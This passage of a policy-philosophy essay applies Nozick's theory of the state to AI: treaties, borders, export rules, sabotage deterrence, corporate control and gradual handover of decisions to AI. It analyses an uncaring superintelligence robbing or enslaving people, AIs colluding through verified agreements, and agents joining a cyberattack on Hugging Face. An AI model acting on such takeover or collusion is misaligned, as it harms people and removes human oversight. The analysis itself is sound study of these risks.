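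Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects countries to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and would let them withdraw at four months' notice. The fastest builders have taken about that long to complete a frontier data centre, so members could react if a country outside the treaty suddenly started catching up. Easy withdrawal preserves more of a country's independence, but it also means that other countries can rely less on its promise to abstain.

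The rules may also favour whoever helps to write them. Ball warns that regulators tend to defer to the companies they regulate, often without any corruption, because the companies know more. Ball adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and that doctors, lawyers and other professions threatened by AI might lobby just as hard. But the draft treaty could protect leading companies from new competition even if they didn't lobby. Models above the limit could stay in use if they were trained before the treaty took effect, while newcomers could not train equally large ones for as long as it lasted.

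That makes it important to decide how such a ban would end. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when developers could safely do more, and warns that some people may spend heavily to keep the limits in place after the danger has passed. A company that makes its money from a strong old model would have a strong incentive to do this.

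## Separate territories and federation as alternatives to one protector

A treaty on AI would leave its members as separate countries, each with its own army and courts. Nozick thought rival protective agencies might end up in a similar position by dividing the land between them or agreeing on a common court. Both arrangements might be lasting alternatives to a single protector if borders hold and agencies that share a court can still leave the federation, although Nozick treated them as ways for one agency or system to become dominant.

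### What keeps a border in place

A border can hold because force weakens with distance. Suppose agency A has 1,100 guards, agency B has 1,000, and their bases are 100 kilometres apart. Guards who travel get tired, need supplies and know the area less well, so each force keeps only a fraction r of its strength for every kilometre it moves. The border is x kilometres from A's base, where the two forces are equally strong:

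1,100 × r^x = 1,000 × r^(100 − x)

| Strength lost per kilometre | Distance from A's base to the border |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55 km |
| 0.2% | 74 km |
| 0.1% | 98 km |
| 0.05% | No border, because A is stronger even at B's base |

If guards lose 1 percent of their strength per kilometre, A's lead of 100 guards moves the border only 5 kilometres past the midpoint. If a new road cuts the loss to 0.1 percent, B keeps little more than its own base, even though A hasn't hired any more guards. Better transport can therefore end a division of territory that was stable for centuries.

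Natural barriers make borders less sensitive to small changes in relative strength. If a strait lies halfway between the two sides' bases, and crossing it reduces an attacker's strength by 30 percent, the border stays at the strait until one side is about 43 percent stronger than the other.

Trade can also weaken the separation between territories. When a merchant from A's territory claims that one of B's clients cheated her, the agencies have the same problem as if the two people were neighbours. The more often this happens, the more both agencies gain from a common court, so a peaceful border may lead to a federation.

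### What members of a federation have to share

Agencies in a federation need rules about which agency handles which case, and a court whose decision is final when they disagree. Each agency can keep its own guards, managers and prices, and much of its own law.

For example, agency A may fine clients who play loud music at night, while agency B allows it. A can enforce its rule among its own clients without asking B. The agencies need a common rule only when one of A's clients lives next to one of B's. They might agree to apply the rule of the listener's agency and let the common court settle any remaining disagreements.

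How much of its own law an agency can keep depends on where its clients live. If ten equal agencies have clients mixed at random, nine out of ten disputes are between clients of different agencies and need common rules. If each agency has its own district, most disputes are between clients of the same agency. A federation therefore leaves its members more freedom when they also have separate territories, as Swiss cantons and American states do.

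### Whether a federation is a state under another name

Nozick counted agencies with a common court as one system. Anarchists answer that the agencies can leave and that no body has final authority over all of them. In Friedman's version, for instance, each pair of agencies makes its own contract, so ending one contract doesn't end the others.

Cowen says that even the small local cartels he expects agencies to form would each be a government. He also thinks governments are so common because stable outcomes mainly take that form. But many stable governments are federations, so his argument doesn't show that a cartel's members must lose all their independence.

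Cowen likened these cartels to the Swiss confederacy, whose history supports his prediction that they would merge. In 1847, seven Catholic cantons refused the confederacy's order to dissolve an alliance they had formed. The confederacy's army defeated them within a month, and in 1848 Switzerland adopted a constitution with a much stronger central government.

As a practical test, a union is not a state if a member can refuse a ruling, leave, and still protect its people at a cost they can bear. The European Union can punish a member that refuses a ruling. In 2021, its court fined Poland €1 million a day for disobeying an order about Polish judges, and the EU deducted the money from its payments to Poland. But Britain left in 2020 and kept its army and its military alliances, so the EU is not a state by this test. The United States is a state, because eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and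 1861 and lost a war over it.

An agency with a contractual right to leave Cowen's network might still fail the test if it has no other network to join. If the network covers 95 percent of the population, an agency that leaves has no agreed way to settle most of its clients' disputes. But if there are two networks of similar size, the agency can join the other, much as New England's banks left the Suffolk Bank for a rival.

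A strong agency may be able to leave a federation that a weak one can't, so by this test the same federation can be an alliance for the strong agency and a state for the weak one. A federation that every member can leave safely passes the test, but it will have trouble enforcing rulings against its strongest members, which are the ones the others most need protection from.

### Whether AI power has territory

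Much of what goes into AI is in a particular place. A government can inspect a large data centre or cut off its electricity. The engineers who train models live under some country's laws. Officials can check where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away.

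But power based in one place can reach people everywhere. The two Anthropic models that the US government restricted in June 2026 were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). American authority over models that people use through an American company hardly weakens with distance.

Computing power is also easy to rent from abroad. A Chinese company that can't import the best American chips could use them in a Malaysian data centre. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces a US rule intended to close this gap. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

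Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for some American buyers. The data-centre requirement depends on where the customer is based rather than where the data centre is. American and Chinese customers could therefore use the same building in Malaysia under different rules, much like clients of rival agencies who live on the same street.

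Trained models are harder to keep within a border. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no AI company had yet reached the third of five security levels, the one that should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Stopping a determined government takes level four or five. Security may have improved since, but a single successful theft is enough to take a copy across the border.

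Stealing a model can eliminate the developer's lead in quality, but the thief still needs chips to run it. Someone with a few dozen chips can run a few copies, while the developer may run hundreds of thousands.

Online attacks also lose little strength with distance, as in the last row of the table above. If nothing else slowed attackers, the side with the better AI could win everywhere. Defenders can create barriers similar to a strait by disconnecting important systems from the internet or by proving that their software is secure. Such barriers may affect how far AI power can be divided between territories more than distance does.

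### What the United States, China and Europe have agreed or built

The United States and China have begun to manage their rivalry without a common authority. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned an AI dialogue for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

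The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he expected the agreement to last despite the two countries' competition over AI.

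The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI did not appear in any written statement after their talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The two leaders disagree even on the general aim. In Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warns that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wants AI to stay under human control.

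These arrangements are not a federation, because the two countries have no common court and either could stop answering calls on the incident channel and be about as safe as before. They are closer to separate territories that can contact each other. The channel could still prevent a war. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, officials could explain what had happened before anyone retaliated.

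The two countries have not accepted a division of territory either. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over American limits on chips. The rule on remote access took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China has ordered few of the most advanced chips it may buy from Nvidia, because it is trying to develop its own. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If China catches up, the US will no longer be able to weaken it by withholding chips, so the division will be firmer.

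Europe also wants more computing power within its borders. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe plans seven large computing centres for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). The EU's envoy for industrial AI has proposed raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030, according to *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (EUbusiness, November 2026).

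These centres would make it harder for the US to switch off European services, provided that Europeans also had good models to run. But the centres would probably depend on American-designed chips, at least at first, and the US could refuse to supply replacements. Europe also has bargaining power, because manufacturers of the best chips need machines from the Dutch company ASML, so separation is expensive for both sides.

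### One project for the United States and its allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also describes a federation for building AI. The United States, its allies and leading companies would pay for one series of very large computing clusters and train the most advanced models there. The arrangement is based on the F-35 fighter, which the US developed with allies whose level of access depended on how much they contributed.

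The project would start with one trial model, and the partners would decide on each larger investment as they went. It wouldn't ban private developers from training their own models, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Other buyers would get older chips once the project had moved on to the next generation. Companies could then join the project, build on its models or train smaller ones. The West might go "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one" at the frontier.

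That would create a dominant developer on purpose. The argument for it is that a project with a clear lead could take its time over safety, and that several governments would be watching it. Allies could also make the project less frightening to China, because a secret plan for a surprise attack would be hard to carry out with so many partners. China would still be outside the project, and if it couldn't win the race, it would have to accept American dominance, negotiate, or use coercion, such as sanctions, cyberattacks or even military strikes.

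No rule in the proposal stops the largest member from outgrowing the rest. The US government would make the final decisions, and American security agencies would guard clusters on American soil. Allies could object ("voice") or leave ("exit"). They would have some leverage at first, because they could threaten to start a rival project with Dutch machines, East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But East Asian countries rely on the US for defence against China, so this threat is not very convincing.

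Leaving would also become harder over time. An ally that sent its best researchers to the project and left after five years might keep a copy of the latest model, if the project shared its weights at all, but it would have no cluster to train the next one. An ally could reduce this risk by insisting that the partners spread the clusters over several countries, but this would make the project slower and less secure. In one experiment, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way, and more sites would make theft easier.

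### Threats to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that rivals could restrain each other without sharing anything. Under what it calls *mutual assured AI malfunction*, a country that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. A rival might begin with spying and covert tampering, then launch cyberattacks on data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them.

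They think the leading powers are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. To make it more stable, they recommend that countries explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

Under this arrangement, a country holds back because it fears losing its project, so deterrence needs both good intelligence and reliable sabotage. In an invented example, a country gains 10 if it wins the race and loses 5 if rivals wreck its project. If rivals notice 80 percent of such projects and stop 70 percent of those they notice, 44 percent succeed, and the country gains 1.6 on average by trying. If rivals notice 90 percent and stop 90 percent of those, only 19 percent succeed, and the country loses more than 2 on average.

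In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that a country may not see a rival's progress clearly and can't be sure of stopping it with one attack. These problems are smaller for nuclear deterrence because a country usually knows when missiles have hit it and threatens to retaliate afterwards, whereas sabotage has to work before the rival succeeds.

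A bigger problem is that the threat may weaken when it matters most, because a country that is pulling ahead can use its better AI to defend its computers and hide its progress. Its rivals then have a reason to strike while they still can. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes a similar "first-strike instability", in which countries that believe somebody is about to take over the world with AI have a reason to attack first, even if the feared AI is impossible to build.

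An agreed limit on AI training would make countries less likely to attack because of a misunderstanding. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets such a limit, though it also allows sabotage as a last resort. Sabotage threats restrain only countries that have capable enemies. They do little to stop one company from outgrowing the others in the same country, and a country that can't carry out sabotage can't protect itself by threatening it.

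### Many AIs bound by voluntary exchange

The computer scientist Mark Miller and his colleagues Peterson and Duettmann at the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, want to keep power spread out even after AI surpasses people. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, they argue that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, because people and institutions with different goals solve problems together by trading and making requests of each other. They would add many AIs to this system instead of trying to build one AI with perfect values.

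If no AI could overpower the others, each would find it easier to get what it wanted by trade than by force. Miller and colleagues therefore rely heavily on secure computers, which would let programs cooperate without being able to seize each other's data. They cite seL4, an operating system core that has a mathematical proof of security and withstood a simulated attack. Owners would also select and inspect their AIs, limit their powers, reward cooperation and monitor the results, so that if one safeguard failed, another could make up for it.

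Peterson and colleagues argue that if the makers of a single superintelligence have enough control to give it the right goals, they have enough control to distribute the technology widely instead. This is true, but the makers may not want to. A company or government with a large lead would have to give up that lead, and its rivals would have to trust that it had not kept something better for itself.

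Many AIs won't necessarily restrain each other, either. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, though AIs with different makers and goals might have behaved differently. But *Welcome New Players* acknowledges that AIs may be able to read and verify each other's code, which could help them make binding agreements that people can't join. As Cowen warned about protective agencies, parties that cooperate well may also cooperate against everyone else.

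In this proposal, the strongest member is held back only by the combined strength of the others. The Foresight Institute chapter concedes that this could fail if one member became nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. Suppose a company starts with 5 percent of the world's computing power and doubles it every year, while everyone else's grows by 10 percent a year. The company would match all the others combined in about five years. It could do this entirely through voluntary exchange, by selling a service people like and using the money to buy chips. To prevent that, somebody would have to limit its growth without its consent.

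Peterson and colleagues accept something like this in another part of their plan. To protect people from future weapons built with nanotechnology, they propose a network of automatic defences that watch each other and act immediately against any that break the rules. They say it would have an "effective monopoly of force", though no single person or company would control it and it would enforce only rules against coercion. But nobody could refuse its decisions and leave, so by the test above it would be a state, even if all its members were machines.

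The countries would also have to switch the network on at the same time, since the first to have it working could use it to attack. Peterson and colleagues see no simple answer to this danger.

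## Whether nobody chooses the outcome, and whether that would justify it

A company that bought most of the world's computing power with the profits from a popular service could point out that its customers had only wanted the service. Nozick similarly thinks a dominant protective agency can become a state without anyone intending it or violating another person's rights. Even if he is right, people may have no duty to obey such a state and may not live well under it.

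### What people want at each step

On Nozick's path to a minimal state, people make four main kinds of decision.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the stronger agency | Clients | To be safe |
| Setting up a common court | Agency executives | To stop expensive fights |
| Banning risky private enforcement | The dominant agency | To protect clients from wrongful punishment |
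| Protecting independents | The dominant agency and its clients | To pay what they owe |

Nozick's invisible-hand explanation fits the clients' decisions well, but the agencies' executives design the common court on purpose. If there are only two agencies, their executives know that the court will have the last word on nearly everyone's disputes. If a thousand agencies sign separate contracts, nobody designs the resulting system, but it is also less like a state because nobody can impose a ban on its behalf.

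The ban is harder to describe as an invisible-hand process. In the critique republished by the Mises Institute, Rothbard follows Childs in calling it a "conscious, highly visible decision". That is true, but it doesn't by itself refute Nozick. Traders who accept silver for their grain also know what they are doing. An invisible-hand explanation requires only that the overall pattern can arise without anyone aiming at it. The agency's executives could forbid punishments based on reading tea leaves just to protect innocent clients, even if they had never heard of a state.

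The comparison with money is limited, because no single trader turns silver into money, whereas one agency creates the ban. Its executives have to announce the ban to everyone in the territory, so even if they don't want a state, they know they are taking the final say over how others may punish their clients. Nozick therefore explains how an agency could become dominant without a plan better than how it could become a state without one.

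Lind, in *The Failure of Nozick's Invisible-Hand Justification of the Political State*, objects that Nozick also changes his view of human nature. At first, people need agencies because they judge their own cases unfairly and feud endlessly. Later, when the dominant agency owes compensation to independents, Nozick assumes that people generally do what morality requires. Lind argues that people that moral would hardly need agencies in the first place. But if people are as quarrelsome as Nozick first describes, the clients of an all-powerful agency won't pay the compensation, and the process stops at an ultraminimal state.

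The choice is less stark than Lind suggests, because most people could be decent and still need protection from the few who aren't. If one person in 20 is dishonest, someone who deals with 50 people a year can expect to meet two or three. Decent people also misjudge their own quarrels. But clients who overestimate what others owe them will probably also underestimate the compensation they owe the independents, who can no longer make them pay.

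### A race that nobody admits to controlling

Unlike Nozick's clients, AI developers openly try to come first. But a company can want the best model without wanting to rule anyone, just as an agency can want the most clients without wanting a state. Each developer may believe that it would use a lead more responsibly than its rivals would, and if they all believe this, they will all race.

Many people in the industry seem to expect an outcome they don't want. Dean Ball, who proposed the certification scheme for AI developers and now works for OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that there is a "silent consensus" that AI will increasingly control governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people expect this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think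 it is good. He urged his audience to reject the consensus. OpenAI published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting that the views are Ball's own.

Others doubt that anyone is really helpless. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, describes AI companies that say only the government can slow them down, and a government that leaves the pace to the market. Both give China as the reason they can't stop. Rhodes calls it a myth that people can do nothing. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only the people building it can keep humanity safe.

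The claim that nobody chose an outcome is more convincing when many people each have little influence over it. In Schelling's model of segregation, one household can't change the result by staying where it is. But only a few American companies build frontier AI, and the US government has already made one of them switch off two models. A developer that stopped alone might give the lead to a rival, so each can truthfully say that it can't end the race by itself. That doesn't excuse it from seeking an agreement with the others or asking for a law that binds them all.

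### Why a possible history is not enough

The anarchists claim that every state violates rights, so one possible state that doesn't is enough to answer them. But a story about how a state could have arisen without violating rights doesn't show that any existing state did, just as a thief's account of how he might have bought a bicycle doesn't entitle him to keep it.

Nozick's own theory of property agrees with this. In the second part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he argues that whether people are entitled to what they have depends on how they actually got it. They may, for example, have taken something nobody owned or received it from someone who gave it freely. It would be odd to apply a weaker test to a monopoly on force than to ordinary property.

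Rothbard concludes that Nozick should want to abolish every existing state and then wait for the invisible hand to produce a legitimate one. He adds that even a legitimate origin would not justify a state forever, because people can't permanently give up control of their own will, let alone their children's.

Nozick could avoid the first conclusion. Lind notes that Nozick also says a state is justified if it is better than the best anarchy people can reasonably hope for, and a state that began in conquest could pass that test. But most of Nozick's argument is about whether a state could arise by permissible steps, which is a very different kind of justification from comparing results.

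Investigators could examine the actual history of a dominant AI company and find out, for example, whether it won its customers with better products or stole its rivals' models. Its records would probably be much better than those of the first kings.

### Being useful and having authority

Nozick says the dominant agency has the same right as everyone else, plus the strength to exercise it against everybody. In a passage Lind quotes, he writes that "no new rights and powers arise" when people form an association.

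Lind thinks Nozick breaks the rule that an agency can have only the rights its clients give it. Lind argues that a powerful person may not stop others from enforcing their rights just by promising to compensate them, so clients can't give an agency the right to do so, however many of them there are. Nozick would reject Lind's claim about individuals, because he thinks anyone may stop a dangerous punishment if they compensate the punisher for the resulting disadvantage. So Lind's objection works only if Nozick's principle of compensation is wrong.

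The philosopher A. John Simmons raises a different problem in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999). To justify a state is to show that having it is morally acceptable and better than having none. Simmons calls a state legitimate with respect to a particular person only if it has the right to impose duties on that person and to be the only one that does so. He thinks this depends on the state's history with that person, and especially on whether the person consented. Similarly, a passer-by who never joined a gym doesn't owe it a fee, even if it is honest, cheap and the best in town.

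The agency's clients have signed contracts, but Joe Bock, who reads tea leaves, has not. The agency may be right to stop Joe from punishing an innocent client, since any bystander could do the same. But that doesn't mean Joe has to obey its other rules or accept it as his judge. Nozick could accept much of this, because he claims only that the agency most people have authorised has the greatest entitlement to punish, not the sole one, though a state normally claims more than that.

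Suppose a power company hires an AI developer to defend a grid that serves ten million households. The developer's contract is with the power company, and the households haven't agreed to anything. Even if it defends the grid extremely well, that doesn't give it the right to decide which districts lose power during an attack.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew a similar distinction in November 2026. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security is worth giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

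### Whether a ruler would look after its subjects

A ruler without authority might still have selfish reasons to treat people well. Mancur Olson's stationary bandit, who taxes a village every year instead of robbing it once, gains when the village prospers. Olson called this stake an *encompassing interest*.

Suppose the village would produce $100 a year without taxes, and produces $1 less for each percentage point of tax. At a rate of 50 percent it produces $50, and the bandit gets $25, the most he can collect. At 80 percent, he would get only $16. He also keeps half of anything extra the villagers produce, so he gains by spending a dollar on roads or guards whenever this raises output by more than two dollars. But the villagers keep only $25. He also ignores some improvements that are worth more than they cost, such as a $10 road that adds $15 to output, because he would get back only $7.50.

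*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies this reasoning to an AI that is far more capable than the best humans and gives human welfare no weight. In the paper's example, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. The table shows four situations, each worse for people than the one before.

| Situation | What restrains the AI |
|---|---|
| A government can punish it | Fines, or limits on its electricity and computing |
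| It is too strong to punish but has rivals | People can move to a rival that takes less |
| It has no rivals and people can't leave | Taking too much now leaves less to take later |
| It has only one chance to take from people | People produce very little until it pays in advance |

In the second situation, the AIs have to take less because people can leave, unlike the peasants whom Konrad and Skaperdas's competing lords fight over. The third is Olson's. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything this year, and s what it can take in each later year, when people have less reason to produce. If it taxes people moderately instead, it gets T every year. When next year's zinc is worth δ times as much to the AI as this year's, taxing is at least as good as robbing if

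T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, δ must be at least 0.78. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be that patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers propose making AI safer by training it to care only about the short term. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because an impatient AI has more reason to rob.

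The most important assumption is that the ruler still profits from what people produce. Thompson defends it in a footnote using *comparative advantage*. Even if the AI were better than people at making zinc, its computing power might be more valuable for designing tiny machines, so it would leave the zinc to people. This gives the AI a reason to use human labour, but not necessarily to leave people their land, energy and metals, since it might get more by using these itself.

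Suppose the AI could put its own machines on the land and get 200 a year after the robbery instead of 10. Robbing people would then bring it 100 in the first year and 200 in every later year, compared with 30 a year from taxes. Robbery would be better however patient the AI is. Patience protected people in the first example, but here the more the AI values the future, the more it gains by taking the land.

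Thompson briefly considers an AI that doesn't need people. It would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them in other ways, such as by polluting. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it isn't clear what they could pay with if it wanted nothing they had. The fourth situation's threat to produce less would be useless for the same reason.

Even where the assumption holds, it guarantees people very little. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people and argues that a patient owner would feed, educate and care for them to keep them productive. That would avoid extinction, but few people would call it good treatment.

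The same assumption matters if people control the dominant AI. The kings Tilly described granted their subjects rights partly because they needed taxes. A ruler whose AI did most of the work and fighting would have much less reason to bargain. How people lived would then depend on what the ruler wanted and whether anyone could remove that ruler.

### Who would control a dominant company

Anthropic's owners settled who would control the company before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes who holds the main classes of shares and how they can vote.

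| Shares | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Class F, a single share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on almost everything |
| Class T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| Class A | The public and the founders | At most 49.9 percent in total |
| Class N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

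If four of the founders agree, they can outvote every other shareholder on most questions. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. That would leave the seven with about 2 percent of the company but still more than half of the votes.

The founders face some limits. They can't choose most of the board, and the trustees who do may not directly hold company stock. If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, their special share follows the public's votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company's rules allow it to be amended.

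The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholders. That protection could let the founders hold back a profitable model they considered dangerous, but it would also protect them from shareholders who thought the founders were being reckless.

The arrangement also weakens the link between power and profit that restrains Olson's bandit. The two special shares pay their holders nothing, and the founders plan to keep only a small part of their other shares. The founders would have less reason to squeeze customers for money, but also less to lose if customers became poorer. Customers would have to rely more on the founders' values, and being a customer or a member of the public doesn't give anyone a vote.

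In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, Cohen argues that libertarians like Nozick overlook this kind of private power, which can grow out of the very cooperation they want to protect. Companies that raised money from the public used to accept more accountability in return. Cohen argues that founders with special shares no longer have to accept it, so that "corporate choices are personal choices".

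Such shares are now common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to Lichtenberg. Investors have had little financial reason to refuse them. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with more than one class have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market.

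Cohen fears that a few very rich people will control systems that everyone else has to use, with only "a night watchman state on life support" to protect the public. Nozick's minimal state would still exist but would no longer be the strongest power in its territory.

Cohen treats work on AI, space travel and gene editing as parts of one effort by technology leaders to decide humanity's future, which is close to what Nozick calls a hidden-hand explanation. This goes further than the evidence. Cohen admits that the leaders' visions differ, and they can't all prevail. The American government also showed in June 2026 that it could still overrule a leading AI company. Cohen's narrower point about corporate control is more convincing. If one company did become dominant, a handful of people might decide how to use its power, and its other shareholders could do little about it.

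### Handing decisions to AI

The people in charge of a dominant company might also leave decisions to its AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also quoted Amodei's earlier remark that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

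Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future", though neither man named Anthropic.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Anthropic said it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios, which published both of Mills's articles, stood by its reporting.

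Castro notes that Altman's and Amodei's stated positions are quite similar. All these companies sell AI that does more and more work without supervision, so their leaders' statements are a poor guide to which company would keep people in charge.

Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The difference is clear in these examples, but a series of tasks can add up to governing. A city might let AI time its traffic lights, then send out its ambulances, plan its police patrols and finally draft its budget. Each step could save lives or money. After ten years, officials might still sign every order but be unable to tell whether it was a good one. The city would have arrived at government by AI without anyone voting for it, much as Nozick's traders arrived at money.

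Unlike those traders, the city council could check along the way whether it was still in control. Once a year, for example, it could have its staff plan the patrols and draft the budget without AI. If the staff could no longer do it, the council would know that it couldn't easily take those decisions back from the AI.
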